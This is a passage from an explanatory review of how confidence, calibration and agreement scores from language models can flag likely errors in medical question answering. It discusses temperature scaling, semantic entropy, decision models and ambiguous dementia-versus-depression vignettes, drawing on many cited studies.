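Stated confidence still seems much worse in models of this size. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B to write a probability for each option on 172 rheumatology questions from the same Spanish exam. Neither model's AUROC exceeded 0.61. They ran a more heavily compressed copy of Qwen3-8B, so the comparison with the 0.76 above is not exact.

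Reading the answer probability now looks less valuable for the strongest models than for the smaller open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. GPT-6 Sol, which also had to write its probabilities, got 171 of the 172 questions right. On 52 harder case descriptions, mostly of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them, it got 77% right, with an AUROC of 0.872. It gave 23 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and all 23 were right. That is a small sample, and most of the cases came from published reports that the model may have seen in training.

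The MIR also shows why exam scores are a poor measure of the value of knowing when to abstain. A right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the least confident tenth of each model's answers was right 30% to 45% of the time, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that abstaining never helped. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right one earned, the break-even point would be 90%, and a model that could rank its answers by their chance of being right would gain a lot by leaving some blank.

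Medical training did not improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. MedGemma-27B's confidence was 4.7 points lower than Gemma-3-27B's, and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. This lowered its ECE by 0.026 but left its AUROC almost unchanged. The extra training mostly lowered confidence on all questions, which can be done without any loss of accuracy by a procedure that takes much less compute.

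### Repairing the numbers without changing the order

That procedure is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their 2017 paper on calibration. It divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying the softmax:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

With T = 2, the made-up scores above become 1.5, 2, 3 and 0.5. The probability of C falls from 84% to 60%, and that of B rises from 11% to 22%. C still has the highest score, so the answer stays the same. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. An evaluator finds T by trying values on a set of graded questions and keeping the one whose probabilities best fit the results.

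*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions in both languages. Raw ECE was between 0.242 and 0.486, and temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, removed 82% to 93% of it. Mariya used the gap between the two highest option probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones. This gap had an AUROC of 0.734 for Qwen2.5-7B on English questions, but only 0.579 for Jais-adapted-7B on Arabic ones. After scaling, a reader could largely trust Jais's average confidence in its Arabic answers, but the gap would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

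Other methods adjust the final confidence value directly. One is Platt scaling, which Byun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, applied to models that answer questions about medical images. It passes each confidence c through an S-shaped curve, whose two constants a and b the evaluator fits to graded answers:

f(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so c₁ > c₂ means f(c₁) > f(c₂). Suppose the curve turns 99% into 80%, 95% into 68% and 85% into 35%. The new numbers may match the model's accuracy far better, but the three answers are still in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. A doctor with time to review the 20 least certain cases will get the same 20 with either set of numbers.

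After calibration, a fixed rule such as "review everything below 80%" will send more cases to the doctor. The hospital could have selected the same cases without calibration by setting its cut-off at 99% on the original probabilities. Calibration makes a cut-off easier to choose and explain, but improving the selection requires a better ranking of the cases.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence, because its effect depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose the top option has 60% on one question, with the other three sharing the rest about equally, while on another question the top two options have 58% and 42%. With T = 2, the first question's top answer falls to 41% and the second's to 54%, so they swap places. Such swaps can move AUROC slightly up or down, but the evaluator chooses T to fit the probabilities, not to improve the ranking.

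Any such repair also depends on the graded cases resembling future ones. Gemma-3-27B had an ECE of about 0.23 on the Spanish exam. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the same model picked answers from fixed options about the contents of patient records, and its ECE was 0.045. Finding a fact in a record is easier than passing a residency exam, and high confidence does little harm to calibration when a model is nearly always right. A value of T fitted to the records would leave the model overconfident on the exam, and T cannot be fitted to a new kind of patient until there are graded cases.

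### Where the probability is missing or misleading

Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. OpenAI now has a separate Decisions interface that returns a probability for each option, and Madrid-García and colleagues used it with GPT-6 Luna. But a hospital still depends on what each company chooses to offer.

Reasoning causes a different problem. Most current models can work through a question in writing before they answer, and by the time the text reads "so the cause is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which is option C", the next letter is almost certain to be C. The real doubt came earlier, when the reasoning could have gone another way. If r stands for a chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability of answering C is

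P(C) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(C | r)

Suppose 60% of the reasoning chains a model might write lead to C and 40% lead to B, and each ends in its letter with 99% probability. The overall probability of C is about 60%, but software that reads the probability of the final letter will report 99% whichever chain the model writes. Asking the model several times and counting its answers would reveal the 60%, which is the idea behind agreement scores.

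The 2025 paper *Multiple Choice Questions* found this effect when it compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. Models were more confident in their chosen option when they had reasoned first. The increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, and calibration got worse for most models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so their figures apply to a model that answers immediately, which is often not how a hospital would want to use it.

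Without an option list, the probability of a diagnosis also depends on its wording and length. Averaging the token probabilities is a common remedy for the effect of length, but it can hide the model's uncertainty entirely. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model gave the wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which consisted of five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but the other four were easy to predict after it, and the average was 0.754. With made-up values of 0.10 for the first token and 0.95 for each of the other four, the average would be 0.78 and the product 0.08.

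The average token probability of an answer mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models answered general-knowledge questions without seeing the options, and their stated confidence was better calibrated than the average token probability. The reverse is usually true for lettered options, so the choice between the two methods depends on the form of the answer.

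The probability a language model gives to a word is not the probability that a patient has a disease, even when the question is yes-or-no. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested this on the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph and asked language models whether the patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options. They wanted the pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before the results of a diagnostic test are known. AUROC here measures how well the probability of "Yes" ranks patients with the disease above patients without it.

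The AUROC averaged 0.499, the same as guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B gave "Yes" a probability between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. Like the imaginary Model C, they could still look fairly well calibrated when this nearly constant probability happened to be close to the share of patients who had the condition. ECE was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but 0.21 and 0.25 for heart failure, which only 11% had. Asking the models for a percentage worked no better (AUROC 0.509).

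The models did extract useful information from the records, but the probability of "Yes" did not reflect it. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier to predict patients' diagnoses from the models' internal representations, it predicted sepsis almost as well as a classifier trained on the raw measurements. Biases unrelated to medicine can also influence a letter's probability. One of the models in Mariya's study chose option C for 49% of the English questions and 60% of the Arabic ones. Both of Gao's models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to test them on patients with known diagnoses, since a good result on exam questions doesn't show how well a model's probabilities predict diagnoses in real patients.

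### Training a model to return probabilities

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which take a case and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. The first to become popular was TypeSafe AI's Jev. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. Their AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. The most accurate decision model got 89% of the questions right, compared with 97% for the best model that writes text.

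Error rates at the same probability differed between models. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, Jev was wrong 1.7% of the time (15 of 877) and Solar Decide Flash 12.8% (96 of 752). A single model's calibration could also differ between sets of questions. Madrid-García and colleagues found that Jev's ECE was at most 0.03 on the Spanish rheumatology questions but 0.174 on the 52 harder cases, which were the most like the novel cases that a doctor would want a warning about. On those 52 cases, Jev's average probability was 66% and its accuracy was 50%.

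Tang and Chen built a medical version, OmniMed-Jev, to test whether this kind of output improves calibration. They started from MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small open model that can read medical images. The prompt lists the options with a marker after each, and a small added network turns the model's internal state at each marker into a score. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the right option. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same images to write its answer as text. This version never gave a usable confidence when asked for one, so they calculated the probability it assigned to each option's wording and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

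When classifying 200 images, OmniMed-Jev had an ECE of 0.081, against 0.259 for the version that writes text. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 69% against 65%, a difference well within chance. OmniMed-Jev was right on 19 images that the text version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 18. The part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers was also similar (0.086 against 0.094, where higher is better). The gain on this task was therefore mostly in calibration. This makes the raw text version a weak baseline, because temperature scaling might have closed much of the gap without a new kind of model.

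Tang and Chen acknowledge that the output format may not explain all of OmniMed-Jev's advantage. A chest X-ray with 14 possible findings gave the text version one answer to learn from but gave OmniMed-Jev 14 separate decisions. Over the whole training set, OmniMed-Jev had 155,729 targets and the text version had 23,558. OmniMed-Jev also had the added network. The test sets were small, with 726 cases across four kinds of task, and came from the same sources as the training images. The text version was more accurate on one of those tasks, counting blood cells.

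Tang and Chen also added a "none" option to every list, hoping that its probability would be higher when the model was wrong. Instead, it averaged 40% when the model's answer was right and 17% when it was wrong. As a predictor of error, it had an AUROC of 0.13, far worse than guessing. They have no explanation for this. A clinic that sent the cases with the highest "none" probability to a doctor would have sent mostly cases the model got right.

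## Asking about the same patient several times

An agreement score needs only the text of a model's answers, so a hospital can compute one even for a commercial model that hides its token probabilities. When a model reasons before answering, the score can also reveal doubt that doesn't show in the probability of the final letter. In 2023, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reported an early medical test of this method, which drew 41 answers to each MedQA question from the model Flan-PaLM and withheld the answers with the least agreement. With 45% withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

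### From repeated answers to a score

The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model the same case n times, in separate conversations.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the share of answers in the largest group, or the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and a model answers eight times: pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) five times, pneumonia twice and myocardial infarction once. The agreement score is 5/8, or 0.625. Entropy takes all the groups into account:

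H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.125 ln 0.125) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. H would be 0 if all eight answers agreed and ln 8, or about 2.08, if all eight differed. If the three answers other than pulmonary embolism had named three different diseases, the agreement score would still be 0.625, but entropy would rise to 1.07. To compare scores based on different numbers of answers, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by its maximum, which gives 0.43 for the original eight answers.

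The answers vary because software picks each token partly at random. A temperature setting, which works like the T in temperature scaling, controls how random the choice is. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the agreement score is close to 100% for any patient. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to zero where they could. They instead changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which made no medical difference in their cases.

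Eight answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model would name a diagnosis. If it would name pulmonary embolism 60% of the time in the long run, about 11% of sets of eight answers will name it seven or eight times, and about 17% will name it three times or fewer.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Answers are easy to group when they are multiple-choice letters, but in free text, different wordings of one diagnosis can look like disagreement. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), Mistral Large answered the same query 500 times and worded its diagnosis in three ways. The entropy was 1.145 bits (about 0.79 nats) when each wording was counted separately, but 0 when answers were grouped by clinical category, because all three wordings belonged to the same one.

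Semantic entropy is entropy computed over groups of answers that share a meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) forms the groups by testing for entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. "Blood clot in the lung" and "pulmonary embolism" entail each other, so they are grouped together. "Saddle pulmonary embolism", a clot lodged where the main lung artery divides, entails "pulmonary embolism" but not the reverse, so those two answers go in separate groups.

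Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether one answer entailed another, because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. The prompt included the original question, since a one-word answer like "pneumonia" makes a claim only in reply to a question. Their program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The test can be too strict. If two of the five answers above had specified a saddle embolism, the groups would have three, two, two and one members. The agreement score would fall from 0.625 to 0.375 and entropy would rise to 1.32, although a doctor would probably start the same treatment either way. In a similar example from Farquhar and colleagues, their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date. The test can also be too loose and hide real doubt, for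 instance by grouping type 1 and type 2 diabetes together.

After grouping, the program can either add up the probabilities of the wordings in each group or count the answers. Counting, which gives "discrete" semantic entropy, worked about as well and needs no access to the model's internals. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the probabilities of the wordings without grouping.

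The tests used open models from 2023, and only one of the five question sets was biomedical. But one result is relevant to novel cases. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training cases.

The method needs more care when each answer is a list of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from all the lists, groups them by meaning and flags a case for review when entropy is high. But if every list contains the same three diagnoses, the pool splits evenly into three groups and entropy is well above zero, even though the lists agree. The score therefore depends on the length of the lists as well as on how much they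 disagree.

### Two measures of agreement on open-ended cases

In *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence and token probability as measures of uncertainty on questions without answer options. They used 418 MedQA questions with the options removed, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios written by two of the researchers. Physicians graded the answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, so the scores are now out of date. GPT-4 got 32% of the journal's cases right.

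For each question, the researchers collected 15 answers and measured agreement in two ways:

- **Counting by GPT-4.** GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 agreed with it.
- **Embedding similarity.** A small language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The score was the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

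On diagnosis questions, agreement between a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model, when measured by embedding similarity, and 0.66 to 0.74 when GPT-4 counted the matching answers. Stated confidence reached 0.70 only with GPT-4, and token probability only with GPT-3.5. Agreement performed best for every model except Llama 3, whose stated confidence did slightly better. Savage and colleagues asked for confidence in the same words that Boie and colleagues later used, and nearly all the models were overconfident.

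Embedding similarity was poorly calibrated because its values bunched between 0.8 and 1.0. An embedding model gives similar embeddings to two short answers to the same medical question, even when they name different diseases. Reading 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right would badly mislead a reader on the journal's cases. GPT-4's counts were spread over more of the scale and had a lower ECE and Brier score.

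A team with graded reference cases can correct the bunching by measuring how often answers at each similarity were right, and then benefit from the better ranking. Without such cases, it can't convert a similarity of 0.85 into a probability, so GPT-4's count is the safer choice. The AUROC ranges overlap a good deal, however, so a team with reference cases should test both methods on its own model.

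Most of the scores worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. The best AUROC of any agreement measure with GPT-4 was 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. With Llama 2 it was 0.77 and 0.56, but with Llama 3 it was higher for treatment (0.75) than for diagnosis (0.68). Savage and colleagues suggest that training text may cover diagnosis more fully, or that treatment questions often have several acceptable answers but only one counted as best. If a model alternates between two reasonable drugs, its agreement score falls even though neither drug would harm the patient.

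### Results on newer models and other specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, including some that exams for doctors rarely cover, such as occupational therapy. The models wrote out an answer and gave the letter of an option, so the researchers could group ten answers by letter without testing for entailment. They shuffled the options before each run, so a model that favors option C whatever it contains would give inconsistent answers and get a lower agreement score.

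Semantic entropy did best overall, ahead of stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities, but its AUROC varied by specialty. In a separate test of GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech and language pathology. GPT-4.1 answered only 31% of the speech and language questions correctly, compared with more than 87% in every other specialty, and none of the ten open models exceeded 35% on those questions. A faulty answer key could explain this low accuracy, and if so, the 0.50 is weak evidence about how well semantic entropy works.

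Testoni and Calixto also looked for a substitute that needs less computation, using the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. They counted its tokens, the questions the model wrote to itself, and the uses of the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought. They used a simple regression to turn the three counts into a confidence score, fitting it to graded answers for 40% of the questions and testing it on the other 60%. Each cell lists AUROC and ECE on the six more common specialties.

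| Score | Answers needed | DeepSeek-R1 70B | s1.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66, 0.168 | 0.74, 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.69, 0.097 | 0.77, 0.128 |
| Signals in the reasoning | 1 | 0.79, 0.014 | 0.77, 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84, 0.051 | 0.86, 0.065 |

The reasoning signals had the lowest ECE, but this comparison favors them because only they were fitted to graded answers. For ranking answers, they recovered much of semantic entropy's advantage with DeepSeek-R1 but none of it with s1.1. The signals also meant different things in different models. More uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1 but with right answers in s1.1, so a hospital would have to refit the regression for each model. It would also need access to the reasoning, which is not available for some commercial models.

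Agreement between runs can also measure confidence when a model gathers its own evidence. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, built an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. They ran it five times on each of 551 cases based on hospital records. Each run could ask different questions and order different tests, so agreement also reflected whether the diagnosis stayed the same when the evidence changed. Consistency of the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the model's token probability. Accuracy was 98.9% in the 49.4% of cases with a consistency of at least 0.90, compared with about 90% across all cases.

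The same cut-off does not work equally well for every model. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each, and rejected questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.3 (on a scale with base-10 logarithms and a maximum of 1.18). This left 334 questions for GPT-4o, raising its accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, and 499 for GPT-4.1, raising its accuracy from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the results for the two image sets combine to 68.3%.) By these figures, the cut-off removed about 77% of GPT-4o's errors but only 50% of the errors made by GPT-4.1, whose answers varied less.

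### Combining agreement with stated confidence

A model that gives the same diagnosis eight times may still state low confidence in it, so a hybrid score can use both kinds of information. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, multiplied the share of answers that chose an option by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it. The hybrid score is the highest such product:

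score = (times chosen / n) × average stated confidence

If a model chooses option A 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80%, and option B eight times with an average of 90%, multiplying each option's share of the answers by its average confidence gives 48% for A and 36% for B, so the score is 48%.

Han and colleagues tested this on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Four models answered each case 20 times. The entropy score in the table is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum for five options. Each cell lists AUROC and ECE.

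| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement score | Entropy score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.17 | 0.78, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72, 0.18 | 0.74, 0.21 | 0.76, 0.14 | 0.77, 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.27 | 0.68, 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.38 | 0.63, 0.36 |

Repeated answers turned a nearly useless score into a good one for Gemini 3 Pro but did not help for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the confidence stated with the first answer had the highest AUROC. Only the hybrid score did significantly better than chance with all four models. It beat the agreement score by just 0.01 to 0.05, and with 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid score after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so it still needs testing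 on new ones.

Calibration improved because all four models were overconfident and the hybrid score can never be higher than the agreement score, so the lower numbers were bound to be closer to the models' accuracy. The same applies to the entropy score. If 18 of 20 answers are the same and the other two share a different option, the agreement score is 0.90 but the entropy score is 0.80. A team with graded cases could get much of this benefit by rescaling the agreement score.

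### The cost in calls and delay

Ten answers use about ten times as many tokens as one. In the ultrasound study, GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and 6,348 tokens to answer a case once. Ten answers took about 16 minutes and 63,956 tokens, and 20 took about 29 minutes and 127,879 tokens. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, took two minutes for 20 answers, but its scores were the least useful. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results.

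Those times are the sum of the separate calls. A hospital could send all the calls at once and wait only for the slowest, but five of GPT-5's 1,880 calls took more than 500 seconds. At that rate, about one patient in 20 would have at least one call that slow among 20, so the software should be able to compute a score without waiting for that answer. A delay of a minute or two matters more in an emergency department than for a report that a radiologist will read in the afternoon.

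Comparing free-text answers adds more model calls. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, and testing entailment in both directions takes 210 checks. Farquhar and colleagues' shortcut, which compares each answer with one member of each group, needs only 28 checks when all 15 agree. A probe can instead estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state while the model processes the question once. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes such probes as a way to avoid using five to ten times as much computing, but they require access to the model's internals.

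Asking repeatedly can also improve the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the ultrasound cases rose from 49% with one answer to 55% when the researchers took the most common of ten answers. The other three models showed no significant change.

### The assumption behind agreement scores

All these scores depend on a model varying its answer when it does not know the right one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes, wrongly, G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and semantic entropy can detect them because the answer may change when the model is asked again. It cannot detect an error that a model has learned and repeats every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC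 of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

The assumption may also explain an odd result in Testoni and Calixto's study. Their smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was among the least accurate, but semantic entropy separated its right and wrong answers better than those of any larger model. A small model probably guesses more often, and guesses vary. When a larger model is wrong, it may more often repeat the same wrong answer.

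Ambiguous cases are a particular problem, because a model can answer consistently even when the evidence supports several diagnoses. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has learned to favor common diseases may answer flu nearly every time. The agreement score then reflects how likely the model is to give each answer, which may be quite different from how likely each disease is.

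In their experiment with gradually released case histories, GPT-4.1 became more accurate as it received more of each history. Across the six stages, the correlation between accuracy and the agreement score was 0.83 on MedQA cases, 0.36 on real dialogues between doctors and patients, and 0.11 on synthetic patients. Stated confidence had a correlation with accuracy of at least 0.98 on all three sets, although it did worse than agreement in most of the comparisons by Savage and colleagues. In this test, asking GPT-4.1 how sure it was gave a better indication of missing information than checking whether it gave the same answer each time. However, six stages are few for a correlation, and a measure that follows average accuracy may not pick out individual errors.

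## Vignettes that could be dementia or depression

An older woman who forgets appointments and has lost interest in her hobbies may have early Alzheimer's disease or depression, which can also impair memory and concentration. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) used this pair of diagnoses to deliberately vary how ambiguous a case is, which isn't possible with existing exam questions.

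Nazzal built 45 short synthetic vignettes from a list of weighted clues. Clues for Alzheimer's included gradual decline over months or years, poor recall even with hints, and a relative's report of decline. Clues for depression included low mood, poor sleep and distress about memory lapses. The weights added up to a score that placed each vignette at one of five levels, from strong evidence for Alzheimer's, through balanced evidence, to strong evidence for depression. At each level, three vignettes were clear, three contained conflicting clues, and three lacked useful information, such as cognitive test results.

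A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, read each vignette under three prompts that differed in the order and labeling of the two diagnoses. It had to choose one diagnosis, state the probability that its choice was right, and indicate whether it needed more information. Nazzal graded 108 of the resulting 135 answers and left out the 27 on balanced vignettes, which had no right answer.

The overall results look good. The model got 93.5% of the graded answers right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident, and its AUROC was 0.876. The table breaks down these results, and each cell shows the number of right answers and the average confidence.

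| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer's | 9 of 9, 85% | 9 of 9, 81% | 9 of 9, 78% |
| Moderate for Alzheimer's | 9 of 9, 85% | **4 of 9, 73%** | 7 of 9, 69% |
| Balanced | not graded, 70% | not graded, 71% | not graded, 64% |
| Moderate for depression | 9 of 9, 81% | 9 of 9, 76% | 9 of 9, 71% |
| Strong for depression | 9 of 9, 85% | 9 of 9, 83% | 9 of 9, 75% |

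### An average that hides the ambiguous cases

All seven errors were Alzheimer's cases that the model called depression. Five of them came from the vignettes with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and conflicting clues, where accuracy was 44% but average confidence was 73%. When the moderate evidence pointed to depression and the clues conflicted, average confidence was similar, at 76%, but the model got every case right. A doctor who saw a confidence of about 75% could not have told which of these two situations applied.

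This doesn't show in the average because the failing condition supplied only nine of the 108 graded answers. On the other 99, the model was right 98% of the time and its confidence averaged 79%. A memory clinic might well see a different mix of patients. If half resembled the failing condition and half the rest, accuracy at these rates would be about 71% and average confidence about 76%, so the model would be overconfident on average.

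Rescaling could also make the problem worse. The model was underconfident overall, so fitting a correction such as temperature scaling to all the graded answers would tend to raise its confidence scores, including those in the one condition where they were already too high.

But the 44% is a very rough figure. It comes from nine trials on only three vignettes, each shown three times with small changes to the prompt, so it is closer to three pieces of evidence than nine. Even if the nine trials were independent, a model that was right 73% of the time would get four or fewer right in about 7% of sets of nine. Nazzal also had 12 graded conditions, any of which could have produced a bad result by chance.

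The model's leaning toward depression is better supported than the exact size of the gap. The other two errors were also Alzheimer's cases with moderate evidence, and the model tended to choose depression on the balanced vignettes too. Nazzal suggests that the model may have given too much weight to signs of depression or used depression as a less committal default, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

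The balanced vignettes may be the clearest sign of overconfidence in the study, although they don't count toward its accuracy, ECE or AUROC. With two options and evenly balanced evidence, confidence should be close to 50%, but the model's confidence averaged 68% over 27 trials on nine vignettes. This comparison assumes that Nazzal's weights put those cases near the midpoint, which no panel of doctors checked. The model's yes-or-no answer about needing more information was "yes" on all 27 trials, which was more informative than its confidence score.

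### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

On the graded cases, the model's confidence fell more when evidence was missing than when it conflicted, even though conflict caused more errors:

| | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36 of 36 | 84% |
| Missing information | 34 of 36 | 73% |
| Conflicting | 31 of 36 | 78% |

Nazzal used a regression to separate the effect of each kind of ambiguity from that of the evidence score. At a given distance from the midpoint, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points and conflicting clues by only 0.1. Nazzal concludes that the model responded appropriately to missing information but not to conflicting clues.

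Across all five evidence levels, confidence was about 4.5 points lower on conflicting vignettes than on clear ones. In the regression, the evidence score accounts for nearly all of this drop, because clues on opposite sides cancel out and move the score toward the midpoint. Conflicting clues therefore lowered the model's confidence only about as much as weaker evidence for one side would have.

It did not need to fall further if the clues are independent and correctly weighted, because four equal clues for Alzheimer's and two against it then amount to the same evidence as two for and none against. But clues are rarely independent in real patients. Low mood, poor sleep and fatigue often occur together, so a model that counts them as three separate reasons to diagnose depression will give them too much weight. That could produce the pattern in the table, though Nazzal did not test it.

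Accuracy with missing evidence and with conflicting evidence differed by only three errors, so the comparison needs repeating on a larger set. The effect of missing information on confidence is better supported, and it fits the experiment by Ren and colleagues in which GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose as it received more of each patient's history.

### Other GPT models on the same vignettes

Nazzal repeated the test with four more OpenAI models.

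| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 93.5% | 7 | 0.876 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |

(For the comparison between models, the paper gives gpt-4.1-nano an accuracy of 94.4% and an AUROC of 0.873, slightly different from its main results.)

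Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models do not necessarily have more informative confidence. The best evidence is gpt-5-nano, which made enough errors for a meaningful AUROC and did poorly on both measures despite being newer than gpt-4.1-nano. The other AUROCs rest on four to seven errors each, too few to rank the models.

The newest model, gpt-5.5, answered every case correctly, including the conflicting Alzheimer's cases. Its average confidence was 78.6%, almost the same as gpt-4.1-nano's. Because it made no errors, its ECE was the gap between its average confidence and 100%, or 0.214, which is worse than gpt-4.1-nano's 0.151. A hospital choosing between the two models by ECE would pick gpt-4.1-nano, even though it missed cases of dementia.

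The failure in the conflicting cases is therefore specific to a small, older model, and these vignettes are now too easy to show where a strong model's confidence becomes unreliable. Harder cases would need to be closer to the midpoint, where doctors may disagree.

### Cases on which doctors disagree

Nazzal could grade the answers because the weights determined which diagnosis was right. Many real decisions have no such answer key, and a study by Dean Ariel and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggests that models are least reliable on these decisions. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the researchers gave six models hundreds of scenarios based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value tests and treatments.

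The models correctly advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. But they recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with a small nodule found by chance. Different chatbots also gave conflicting advice about identical cases, and their rates of unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80%. Ariel, a doctor, said the models made mistakes mainly in cases where doctors also hesitate.

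These are error rates, not confidence scores, and an "error" is any answer that departs from the campaign's advice. That advice takes one side on disputed tests, so some of the errors may be answers a reasonable doctor would defend.

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, kept physicians' disagreements instead of choosing a side. Their cases ask how urgently a person needs care, on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians independently rated each of 667 cases. They disagreed so much on 217 that the researchers treated those cases as ambiguous. Agreement on the ambiguous cases was 0.041, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was bound to be low because the researchers selected these cases for disagreement.

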